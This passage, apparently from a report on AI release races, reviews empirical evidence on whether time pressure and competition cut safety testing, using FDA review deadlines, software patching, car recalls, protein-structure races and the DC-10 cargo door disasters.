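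The incentive would also work differently in a release race, because testing delays all revenue from an unreleased product, while a running reactor earns money only as long as it is safe enough to stay open.

### Software vendors and security flaws

Software vendors often have to fix the same security flaw at the same time, in a kind of race. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used these shared flaws to study how competition affects the time a vendor takes to release a fix, or patch. They separated the effect of rivals in the same market from that of vendors in other markets affected by the same flaw. Both groups were associated with faster patching.

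The effect of vendors in other markets suggests that competition for customers only partly explains how fast companies release patches. A patch can reveal a flaw to attackers, who may then use it against any company's products that still have it. More competition also doesn't always mean faster patching. *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024) examined web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. In data from 2009 to 2018, browser makers released patches sooner when the market was more concentrated.

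Regulators could ground unsafe airlines and shut down unsafe nuclear plants, but none had similar power over ordinary software. Arora and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence that companies can respond to competitive pressure without such a regulator. But it covers repairs to products already on sale, and fast repairs don't show that a company tested well before release.

Suppose company A releases a program with ten flaws and fixes each one ten days after discovery, while company B releases a program with two flaws and takes 30 days to fix each. A study of patching times would rank A higher because it fixes each flaw three times as fast, but A's customers face a total of 100 days of known, unfixed flaws, compared with 60 for B's customers.

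A company that can patch quickly may test less before release, because it expects to fix defects cheaply later. Competition could then speed up releases and repairs while leaving customers with more defects. Fast patching limits the damage if someone reports a flaw before attackers find it, but it can't undo harm done before the patch arrives.

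## The argument for faster release, and the evidence from drug review deadlines

Slow release can do lasting harm too. Someone who dies in March can't benefit from a drug that goes on sale in June, even if three more months of checks made it much safer. Supporters of faster release accept that it lets more defects through, but argue that earlier access can prevent more deaths than those defects cause.

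Suppose a drug regulator is reviewing ten new drugs. Nine of them will each save 50 lives a month once they are on sale. The tenth has a side effect that will kill 3,000 people before anyone notices. If every review took six months longer, 2,700 patients would die waiting for the nine good drugs. If the extra months were certain to reveal the side effect, the slower reviews would still save 300 lives on balance. If they had only an even chance of revealing it, the slower reviews would lead to 1,200 more deaths on average.

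Supporters of faster release therefore need to show only that the last few months of testing find too little, not that testing is useless. Their claim concerns the second link in the causal chain, from weaker testing to more missed defects and more harm. Some of the best evidence on this link comes from drugs, because the United States set review deadlines for its drug regulator in 1992 and researchers could track the drugs afterwards.

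### The 1992 law

Companies can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Before 1992 the agency had no time limit for its reviews, and critics complained more about slow approvals than about rejections. Patient groups wanted treatments sooner, and drug companies wanted more years of sales under patent. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act was a bargain among patient groups, drug companies, Congress and the FDA. Companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA would decide on 90% of applications by a deadline.

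The FDA's review deadline is counted from the day a company submits its application. The agency gets six months for "priority" drugs, which treat a condition that has no satisfactory therapy or significantly improve on existing products. The deadline for other drugs was originally 12 months, but was shortened to 10 after Congress renewed the law in 1997. Congress has to renew the fees every few years and looks at whether the FDA has met its deadlines, so missing them could put much of the agency's funding at risk. In 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

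Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, found that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attributed about two-thirds of the fall, or six to seven months per drug, to the law. The FDA also had more people to do the work, so faster reviews don't necessarily mean that each drug got less scrutiny.

An approval that comes a day late counts against the FDA's target as much as one that comes a year late. The deadlines therefore give the agency a strong reason to finish a review in the last weeks before it is due, and much less reason to hurry once it is late.

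### Estimates of the gains and losses

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster reviews were worth $14 billion to $31 billion, with $7 billion to $11 billion going to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. At $100,000 per year of life, the total equals 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. By comparison, they estimated that drugs that went through the faster process and later left the market for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 55,600 years of life.

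On these figures the law did much more good than harm. But the gain is a sum of money converted into years of life, rather than a count of patients who lived longer, and between a third and a half of it is company profit. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, report similar totals in dollars, with a gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and a loss in safety of at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. The higher loss is based on a value of about $300,000 per year of life. At that value, patients could have lost more than they gained, even if patients and companies together had a net gain.

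The estimate of harm is the weakest part of the calculation. Philipson and colleagues took it from reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA when they suspect a drug has hurt someone, but most such injuries go unreported. The problem is clearest for Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck introduced in 1999 and withdrew in 2004 after researchers found that it caused heart attacks. Going by these reports, Vioxx had killed 1,349 people. Graham and colleagues, in a 2005 study of patients at a large California health provider, estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 heart attacks nationally. If 44% of these were fatal, it killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people.

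Philipson and colleagues assumed that each person who died from taking Vioxx lost 16.2 years of life. Multiplying that by the higher death toll gives between 630,000 and 1 million years of life lost, at least twice the highest estimate of the law's benefits. An FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of deaths as the product of a mathematical model, but the model had the advantage of not depending on people to file reports.

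But a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. If the drug had reached the market six months later and left on the same date, the delay would have prevented roughly a tenth of the harm, saving 63,000 to 100,000 years of life. The law's benefits, as estimated by Philipson and colleagues, would still exceed its harm. If a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, the law did more harm than good. Whether the law was beneficial overall can therefore depend on what reviewers would have found about a single drug.

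*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, compared drugs from before and after the law. It found no significant difference in how often the two groups received a black-box warning, the most serious kind that the FDA puts on a drug's label. This is some evidence that the law didn't make new drugs much more dangerous on average. But the law introduced deadlines and extra reviewers together, so the extra reviewers could have prevented about as many problems as the deadlines caused.

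### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, avoided this difficulty by comparing only drugs reviewed under the law. They looked at 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, including 97 approved in the last two months before their deadlines. The table shows how many drugs in each group later left the market for safety reasons or got a new black-box warning.

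| Time of approval | Withdrawal or black-box warning | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last two months before the deadline | 14 | 83 | 97 |
| Any other time | 7 | 209 | 216 |

Serious problems occurred with 14% of the drugs approved just before the deadline and 3% of the others, so the first group was about 4.5 times as likely to have one. Studies like this usually report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the number of drugs with a problem divided by the number without one. They were 14/83, or 0.169, for the deadline group and 7/209, or 0.033, for the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 5.0. When problems are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates.

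Only 21 drugs had a problem, so the estimate is imprecise. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 13. Even at the lower end, deadline approvals would have twice the odds of a serious problem.

The FDA objected as soon as the study came out. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and called the deadlines "guidelines", KFF Health News reported. Another official had told managers they could miss a deadline if they needed to, but he didn't tell them until that year, so this is weak evidence of how reviewers behaved between 1993 and 2004.

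The agency's more serious objection was that its own database of approval times differed from the one the researchers used. Clark Nardinelli of the FDA and two co-authors addressed the dispute in a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine, which had published the study. A small error in an approval date can move a drug from one group to the other. If four of the 14 problem drugs in the deadline group belonged in the other group, the odds ratio would fall from 5.0 to 2.3 and would no longer be statistically significant.

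A later study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), gives the finding firmer support. Carpenter and colleagues first checked whether the deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs, using 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. They calculated how likely a drug still under review was to win approval in each month. For priority drugs under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and almost 12 times as likely as in the eighth. Before the law, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

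Standard drugs provide an even better check, because their deadline moved. Before 1992 their approvals didn't bunch in month 10 or month 12. Under the 12-month deadline they bunched in month 12, and after Congress shortened the deadline they bunched in month 10. This pattern is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadlines.

Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety records of 337 drugs. Approval in the last two months before a deadline was associated with an odds ratio of 3.27 for a later black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. Their standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 and 1.5 to 32, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had about 70% more safety alerts. Companies also stopped selling particular forms of these drugs, such as one tablet strength, somewhat more often,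 but that difference could easily be due to chance.

These comparisons adjust for the disease, the year, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience with the FDA. The researchers also repeated them on pairs and groups of drugs with similar characteristics. The results varied somewhat, but deadline approvals did not have significantly fewer safety problems in any of these checks.

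Deadline drugs may still have differed from the others in some way nobody measured. The FDA may approve an obviously good drug early and use all the available time on a doubtful one, in which case deadline drugs would have more problems even if the deadline did not affect the quality of review. This is hard to rule out because the comparison group combines drugs approved early with drugs approved late. If doubtful drugs simply take longer, the late approvals should have the worst record. If deadlines cause hasty decisions, drugs approved after the deadline should do better than those approved just before it. Comparing deadline drugs with the early and late groups separately would be more informative than adding further controls to the combined comparison.

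But there is some direct evidence of haste. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time at the end of a review. The inspectors and staff both thought deadlines encouraged a rush to finish drug labels and made it harder to consult outside advisers. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than drugs from before the law. Drugs approved just before their deadlines also seemed less likely to get a committee review, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

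Some of the people the law was meant to help came to regret the push for speed. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS advocate who felt that activists and regulators had, with good intentions, released drugs known to be toxic without rigorous evidence that they worked. The advocate was talking about faster approval in general, not deadlines. The researchers also accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

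### Approvals at the end of the year

Regulators also hurry for reasons other than legal deadlines. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 onwards. December accounted for 18.6% of approvals, compared with about 8.5% if they had been spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries, but neither holiday had this effect in the other region.

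None of these regulators had a formal target for the calendar year, as far as the researchers knew, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers were finishing pending work before a break. This makes the pattern useful for studying time pressure, because the reviewers faced neither a rival about to release first nor a legal penalty for deciding in January.

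Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than drugs for the same disease approved in other months of the same year. This difference was clearly statistically significant in the European data but narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold in the American data. The difference was larger in busier Decembers. In the United States, each December drug had about 10% more reports when December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher.

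A popular drug generates more reports than an unpopular one that is equally safe. Cohen and colleagues therefore controlled for the size of the American market, and the December effect remained. They also checked whether regulators were saving their hardest cases for the end of the year, but December drugs were no more novel than others and hadn't spent unusually long under review.

Companies might also have timed their riskiest applications to arrive when the regulator was busy. To test this, the researchers used submission dates to identify the American drugs due for a decision in December. These drugs had no more adverse effects than others. That makes strategic timing unlikely, but it also raises a doubt about the main result. If many of the drugs due in December were approved then, and December reviews were worse, the group should have had at least slightly more adverse effects. The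 difference may have been too small to detect, because drugs often aren't approved in the month they are due. Or reviewers may have chosen riskier drugs to finish in December, in ways the data don't capture.

Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the deaths involved. American and European regulators approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved in other months had about 1,200 adverse reports each. A 20% increase for the December drugs would mean about 18,500 extra reports a year. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involved a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. Other assumptions raised the figure to as many as 9,000. The problem could therefore be large, but these estimates are not a count of people killed by hasty reviews. A report records only a suspicion that a drug was responsible, and many real injuries are never reported.

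The FDA's response to the study complicates the case against formal deadlines. A spokesperson said that almost 40% of the agency's approvals came in December in the 1980s and up to 1992, and that approvals had been more spread out since, according to *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* in Becker's Hospital Review. The effect in that headline is much larger than the 20% in the paper. The 1992 law gave each drug its own deadline, so it may have reduced the year-end rush while creating many smaller ones.

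### Car plants near full capacity

Outside drug regulation, car factories offer a way to check whether time pressure causes defects. *Plant Operations and Product Recalls in the Automotive Industry*, by Shah, Ball and Netessine, linked production data from North American assembly lines to later recalls. It covers 32 plants and 80 models made by seven companies, including Ford, General Motors and Toyota, between 2000 and 2006.

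The study covers recalls for manufacturing errors, not design flaws. This is sensible because a tired worker can fit a part badly but can't change the car's design. The researchers wrote in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that plants did fine until about 98% of capacity. Beyond that point, they had to rely on overtime or extra workers. In *Overtime and adding options led to auto recalls costing $167 million* (2016), a summary from Indiana University, Ball said that consistent overtime raised a plant's manufacturing recalls by more than 300%.

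The researchers suggest that fatigue makes both assembly and inspection worse, and that temporary staff may do the job less well. Inspectors also missed more mistakes when workers had to switch quickly between optional features. The pressure therefore seems to have caused more defects and also led inspectors to miss more of them, though only the second effect resembles shorter testing.

The study can't establish that overtime caused the recalls. Plants run overtime when a car is selling well, and a fault in a popular car generates more complaints and is easier to notice. The summary's cost estimates also look unreliable, though the link between overtime and recalls doesn't depend on them. The summary gives an average of $200 per car and 10,000 cars per recall, so two extra recalls should cost $4 million, but it puts their cost at $46.2 million.

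### How much would more time have found?

A rushed review does no harm if a longer one would have reached the same decision. This could well be the case for drugs, because most of the testing is over before the FDA's review period begins. By then, companies have usually spent five to ten years on human trials, and FDA reviewers mostly study the results.

If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000 and the trials included 3,000 people, there is a 74% chance that nobody in the trials had it. In that case, reviewers could study the data for another year without finding it. An FDA study, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), concluded that reviewers might not be able to avoid serious safety problems that emerge after approval with the data they currently have. Drugs with priority status or a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have such problems,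 but other easily measured information from the review generally didn't predict them.

That conclusion is probably too strong. Reviewers need time to notice information that is hard to quantify, such as an odd pattern in one trial. Besides deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA decides on the dose, the warnings and which patients shouldn't take it, and much of this happens at the end of the review. More time could therefore prevent injuries even if the FDA approved all the same drugs. Still, nobody has identified the drugs for which more time would have prevented injuries. Carpenter himself said in 2008 that he couldn't point to any single case in which two more months would have made the difference.

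Less time probably does cause more harm when it forces people to rush the end of a review. The evidence from drug deadlines, December approvals and car plants has different weaknesses in each case, but all of it supports this conclusion. The amount of harm is much less certain. If the whole gap in the 2008 study was due to haste, the deadlines led to about 11 extra withdrawals or black-box warnings in 12 years, or roughly one a year. Over the same period the FDA approved about 26 of these drugs a year, and the law brought decisions forward by six or seven months. Those earlier decisions could easily justify one extra failure a year if the drug is little used, but it would be a terrible trade if the drug were as widely used as Vioxx was.

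The trade-off between speed and safety might also be avoidable. Carpenter thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and pay for many more full-time staff. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting how many drugs a regulator can approve in a month, or reviewing drugs approved during a rush a second time before they go on sale. These measures would make the process somewhat less rushed while keeping most of the speed, and they could be equally relevant to a government with a fixed period to examine an AI model.

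The drug reviewers in these studies were working to deadlines, and the car workers were trying to meet demand. Neither group risked losing out to a competitor, so the results don't show whether a firm in a release race would cut its testing.

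## Evidence from scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they race each other because the first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. Other researchers then use the structure to study diseases or design drugs. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* uses this field to test their model, in which the fear of a rival makes scientists stop work too soon. The study is probably the closest test so far of whether rivalry itself makes people less careful.

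### Protein structures as a test case

To work out a protein's structure, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, exposes them to X-rays and fits a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. She can improve the result by growing better crystals or by spending longer on the model. Most journals won't publish her paper until she has uploaded the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a worldwide archive.

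The archive records when a scientist collected her X-ray data and when she uploaded the structure. The time between these dates is a rough measure of how long she worked on the structure. It includes the time spent writing the paper but not the time spent growing the crystals, which can be the slowest stage.

The archive also calculates or checks several quality scores, so scientists can't inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these into an index. The three scores measure how fine a detail the X-ray data can show, how well the model predicts data the scientist held back, and how much of the protein has physically unlikely angles. The index measures how well the scientist did the work, regardless of how important the protein is.

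Finally, the archive makes it possible to identify rivals. It keeps each upload secret until publication, or for a year at most. If two teams upload structures of the same protein before either is public, they must have been working on it at the same time. Hill and Stein count these cases as races. Their main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first released for its protein.

### Important proteins got worse work

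Because no archive records how worried scientists were about rivals, Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential, assuming that promising proteins attract more competitors. They measured this potential by predicting how often other papers would cite the protein's structure, using only what a scientist could have known beforehand, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions are rough, explaining about 18% of the variation in the structures' citation rankings.

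They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. About 10% of the high-potential proteins were the subject of a race, compared with 6% of the low-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Hill and Stein also compared projects run by the same lab head, to account for the possibility that careless scientists prefer important proteins. The high-potential projects still scored about 0.5 standard deviations lower, but the difference in time was no longer statistically significant.

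A more serious possibility is that important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only 10%, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Changing a single amino acid, one of the units that make up a protein, can determine whether the protein forms usable crystals.

### Scientists with less reason to race

To deal with this problem, Hill and Stein used publicly funded structural-genomics groups as a comparison. Since the early 2000s, these groups have tried to solve as wide a range of protein structures as possible. They care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures in the sample appeared in a paper, compared with 83% for other scientists. In a policy brief on the research, Hill and Stein add that university researchers need publications to get tenure, while the structural-genomics groups concentrate on sharing data.

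If important proteins are simply harder to study, both groups should do worse on them. The table shows Hill and Stein's estimates of how each group's work differed between low-potential and high-potential proteins.

| | Universities and companies | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

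The structural-genomics groups spent longer on important proteins, while the other scientists rushed them. Hill and Stein attribute this difference to competition, which they estimate reduced working time on important proteins by over four months, or about 20%, and quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

They consider the quality estimate conservative because the structural-genomics groups published some papers too, so racing may have caused a little of the fall in those groups' quality.

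But the estimate could also be too high. It assumes that important proteins were harder than other proteins by the same amount for both groups. The structural-genomics groups generally chose smaller and less-studied proteins. A group that wants broad coverage can drop a difficult protein and try another, whereas a university lab may keep working on a famous one for years. The university labs would then have more of the difficult important proteins, and lower scores, even if they never rushed. Adjusting for protein size hardly changes the result, but it can't rule out this explanation.

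The structural-genomics groups also finished over a year sooner on average, partly because they often didn't write a paper, and their work was no worse. Comparing the two groups' working times is therefore a poor way to judge how careful each was. The change within each group is more informative.

A fall of 0.4 standard deviations can matter for drug design. By one rule of thumb, a structure is useful for this only if its data show details of 2.5 ångströms or smaller (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In this sample, 0.4 standard deviations is about 0.2 ångströms, enough to move a structure from 2.4 to 2.6 and past the cutoff. About 35% of the structures from universities and companies missed the cutoff. A less detailed structure may still be good enough for someone who only wants to know what the protein does.

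### A survey with imaginary rivals

Hill and Stein also ran a randomised survey, which avoids the problem that some proteins may be harder to work on than others. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having promising early results. Some read that the chance of another team working on a very similar project was below 10%, and others read that it was above 90%.

Scientists who expected no rival planned to spend 17 months finishing the project, while those who expected one planned to spend 11. The scientists also said whether they would do six kinds of check, such as repeating key experiments, reviewing the analysis and proofreading the paper. An index of their answers fell by only 3.4% when a rival was likely. The most substantive checks, repeating the main experiment and running additional ones, fell by 5% to 10%.

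So the scientists planned to save about a third of their time while keeping nearly all of their checks. They may have intended to work longer hours or put other projects aside. They may also have planned to do the same checks less thoroughly, which the index wouldn't detect, or been reluctant to admit they would skip any. The survey is good evidence that rivalry makes scientists hurry, but much weaker evidence that it makes them careless.

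A larger version of the experiment, with 8,237 replies from ten fields of science, had similar results. Planned working time fell in every field, and the index of checks fell in almost all of them. Only about 8% of the researchers invited took part, and people who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply. Random assignment makes the groups given the two versions of the survey comparable, but it doesn't correct for differences between the researchers who replied and those who didn't.

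### Why actual races seem to have no effect on quality

The most obvious test is to compare structures that were in a race with structures that weren't. Hill and Stein found that scientists finished the raced structures about five months sooner, but the two groups were almost identical in quality. The raced structures scored 0.018 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

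This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks, because scientists can react only to the rivals they expect. Suppose there are 1,000 human proteins and 1,000 bacterial ones. Scientists know that human proteins attract more competitors, so they rush all of them, which lowers the quality of those structures by 0.2 standard deviations. Rivals then appear for 110 of the human proteins and 80 of the bacterial ones. Most of the rushed structures faced no race, so the raced structures score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower on average than the others. Comparing all the human proteins with all the bacterial ones would reveal the full 0.2.

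Hill and Stein made this kind of comparison using an instrumental variable, a characteristic that affects the outcome only through how much competition a project faces. Their instrument was whether a protein came from a human. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were about 0.2 standard deviations worse. The method divides the second figure by the first, which gives an estimate that going from no chance of a race to certainty would lower quality by about seven standard deviations.

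That number shouldn't be taken literally. The same method implies that the certainty of a race would shorten a project by more than five years, although the average project took less than two. Hill and Stein note that their data contain no change in competition nearly that large. The more meaningful result is the difference of 0.2 standard deviations between human and other proteins.

Even this result depends on the assumption that human proteins differ in quality only because they attract more competition. Hill and Stein found that human proteins were, if anything, slightly less complex by the measures they had, but the proteins could be harder to crystallise for reasons those measures miss. Hill and Stein tried the five most common species and chose humans because no other species strongly predicted races. Human origin was also one of the characteristics that helped predict potential, so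 this test overlaps with the earlier one.

The five-month difference in working time is also puzzling. If scientists didn't know which proteins would end up in a race, they should have finished the raced ones only a few days sooner. If they did know, and rushed by five months, quality should have suffered more. One likely explanation is that the sample includes only the first structure released for each protein, so every raced structure came from the winning team, and fast teams tend to win.

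The simple comparison therefore doesn't refute the theory, but the instrument gives it little support. The comparison with structural-genomics groups is the best evidence that competition reduced quality, and the survey is the best evidence that it reduced the time spent.

### The cost of doing the work again

Other scientists later recovered about 75% of the quality lost to racing. Hill and Stein estimated this by replacing each structure with the best version uploaded since.

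These repairs took a long time because a second team usually has to grow new crystals and start again. Suppose a careful structure takes a year and a rushed one takes six months. If one team rushes and another then redoes the work carefully, the field gets a careful structure after 18 months instead of 12.

Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, assuming a cost of about $120,000 per structure. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

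The upper figures are probably too high. They include all 54,816 repeated structures, but a later team clearly improved the quality in only 20,420 of them. Even some of those improvements may have had little to do with racing, since scientists also return to a protein to study it with another molecule. A second team can also sometimes save work by starting from the first structure.

However, these figures leave out the cost of waiting for a better structure. Later teams that improved a structure did so 3.1 years after its first release on average, and the best version took 4.1 years. Racing made important structures available about four months sooner, so a drug developer who needed a good one could easily have lost more time than the race saved.

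### How much second place really costs

The pressure to rush depends on the reward for being first, which is hard to measure in most industries. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured it in 1,611 races where both teams had finished their protein structures before either structure became public.

In one of these races, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of a protein complex in March 2013, a week before a team at Leiden University uploaded its structure of the same complex. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine published in Science and received 52 citations over the next five years, while Leiden published in a less prominent journal and received 39.

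Coming second was a setback, but the winner was far from taking all the credit. On average, losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones, so the winner got 56% of the pair's citations. Losing papers were also about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Over the next five years, losing scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other work, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer.

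Papers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's received about as many citations as the winner's paper, while those eight months behind received about half as many. Some of the slower teams may have had weaker papers anyway. Still, a scientist who expects to lose by only a few weeks has little reason to skip an important check.

Scientists believed losing a race was much worse than this. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists about an imaginary project good enough for a top journal. The table compares their answers with the outcomes of all the races and of those most like the imaginary project.

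| | Scientists' estimate | All races | Similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a race between submission and publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The scientists may have been thinking of looser kinds of overlap than two teams solving the same protein, which would explain some of the gap in the first row. But they were far too pessimistic about every outcome.

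These beliefs alone could cause a lot of rushing. In the earlier worked example with four rivals, a firm would test for 7.7 months if the runner-up received 79% as much as the winner, which is the real figure for citations. If it believed the scientists' estimate of 41%, it would test for only 4.0 months. Telling people that they lose less than they think by coming second might reduce rushing without changing the rewards.

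eLife and PLOS Biology have also tried to change the rewards by promising to consider papers from teams that narrowly lost a race. Structural biologists once had an informal rule, usually followed, that when one team crystallised a protein, others would let that team finish the structure. The rule ended the race before the stage where rushing does the most harm, but it broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

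### When a product can injure people

Hill and Stein expect to see the same pattern in other fields where people agree on which projects are most promising, lose a lot by coming second, and can steadily improve their work with extra time. *Racing to Release* (2026) uses their framework to study open AI models. The condition about extra time is the least certain to hold for safety testing, because running different tests may keep revealing new defects, but repeating the same test may reveal nothing after the first week.

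A poor protein structure wastes money and delays research, but it doesn't usually hurt anyone directly, and another team can solve the structure again. These scientists also don't face the lawsuits and regulators that can restrain a firm, so a firm might cut its testing by less than the scientists cut their work. But any cut in testing a product that can injure people could do much more harm, including deaths, which can't be undone.

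Hill and Stein mention one case closer to product safety. During its Covid-19 vaccine trial, AstraZeneca accidentally gave some volunteers half doses. Hill and Stein think the mistake probably came from extreme time pressure, and scientists said the error made them less confident in the results. Correcting the trial would have meant enrolling new volunteers and starting again.

The fall of 0.4 standard deviations also doesn't translate into a number of injuries. The quality index measures how good a structure is overall, but a product can be excellent overall and have one fatal defect. One hurried firm might drop ten tests that would have found nothing, while another might drop only the test that would have found the fatal defect. The second firm would have cut its testing by less but done far more harm.

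## Evidence from aircraft and phone failures

Unlike the protein study, which measured quality in general, accident inquiries focus on a particular defect. The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, the Boeing 737 Max and Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 all competed closely with a rival's product, and investigators examined their failures in detail. These cases can show how a race might lead to a failure and what else could explain it, but they can't show how often races end badly, because they were chosen for having failed.

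### The DC-10

McDonnell Douglas designed the DC-10 to compete with Lockheed's L-1011, another three-engined wide-body airliner. In *DC-10 Case*, Fielder explains that the market could support only two manufacturers of such large planes. Because Boeing's 747 was already established, either Lockheed or McDonnell Douglas would have to withdraw at a heavy loss. The DC-10 carried its first passengers on 5 August 1971 and the L-1011 on 26 April 1972, according to AeroXplorer's *The Story of the Death Trap DC-10 Airplane*. Lockheed was late largely because its engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt.

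The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards, so only its latches stopped the air pressure inside the plane from pushing it open. An electric motor closed the latches. A worker then pulled down a handle, which slid locking pins behind the latches and shut a small vent in the door. If the latches hadn't closed fully, the pins were supposed to block the handle, leaving the vent open so that the plane couldn't pressurise.

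But the linkage could bend. Tests showed that about 120 pounds of force would close the handle and the vent without engaging the pins, and could also turn off the cockpit warning light.

Losing the door was especially dangerous because the cables that controlled the tail ran through the beams of the cabin floor. If the cargo hold suddenly lost its air, the pressure in the cabin above could push the floor down and cut or jam the cables.

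McDonnell Douglas and the FAA had early warnings. A cargo hatch blew off during certification tests in 1970, and the FAA ordered a correction, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. By May 1972, three airlines had reported that the motors sometimes failed to close the latches. On 30 May, the company recommended heavier wiring, but airlines didn't have to install it.

On 12 June 1972, a worker in Detroit had to use his knee to force the door handle shut on an American Airlines DC-10 that did not have the new wiring. The door blew off over Windsor, Ontario, at 11,750 feet, and part of the floor collapsed. The crew lost most control of the tail but managed to land. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) lists 11 minor injuries among the 67 people on board.

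In July 1972, the NTSB recommended making it physically impossible to close the handle unless the pins were in place, and adding vents between the cabin and the hold so that the floor would survive the loss of a door. The FAA replied the next day that airlines were inspecting the doors and making some modifications, but that full venting might not be feasible.

FAA staff had also drafted an airworthiness directive, which would have forced airlines to fix the door. The agency never issued it. Instead, its head, John Shaffer, made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas that the company would send airlines service bulletins recommending a fix. Lockheed's plane had entered service less than seven weeks before the accident. Fielder argues that a public directive would have helped Lockheed by drawing attention to the problem, and that the FAA was responsible for promoting the aviation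 industry as well as for safety.

Two weeks after the accident, Dan Applegate, a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor for the doors, wrote a memo to his managers about the proposed fixes. He expected doors to come open again during the plane's service life and thought this would usually destroy the aircraft, according to a biographical article, *Dan Applegate*. But Convair's contract required it to raise objections to the design early or pay for later changes. Its managers feared having to pay to modify every DC-10, so they didn't pass on the warning.

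On 3 March 1974, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost the same door shortly after leaving Paris. This plane was full, so its floor carried more weight and collapsed further than in the Windsor incident. The crew lost control, and all 346 people on board died.

McDonnell Douglas was supposed to fit a support plate to this door before delivery, to stop anyone from forcing the handle. Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* reported that three inspectors had signed records showing the work as complete, but the plate was missing. The locking pins were also badly adjusted, so a worker could close the handle without unusual force.

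More testing before the DC-10 went on sale probably wouldn't have made much difference, since a test had already exposed the danger in 1970. The manufacturer and the FAA then had almost 21 months between the Windsor accident and the Paris crash to fix the door properly. The FAA issued a directive within days of the Paris crash. The amended version, *AD 74-08-04* (1975), grounded any DC-10 without the inspection windows and warning signs described in a bulletin issued in June 1972, one week after the Windsor accident.

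An earlier directive might not have saved the Turkish plane. According to the FAA's account of the crash, the plane's records already showed the modifications as complete, so an airline checking them would have found nothing left to do. But a directive requiring the NTSB's first recommendation would have addressed the design instead of relying on a worker to check the pins. After the crash, the NTSB reported in *A-74-27-29* (1974) that the pins were still hard to see through the inspection window, even with a flashlight.

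### The 737 Max

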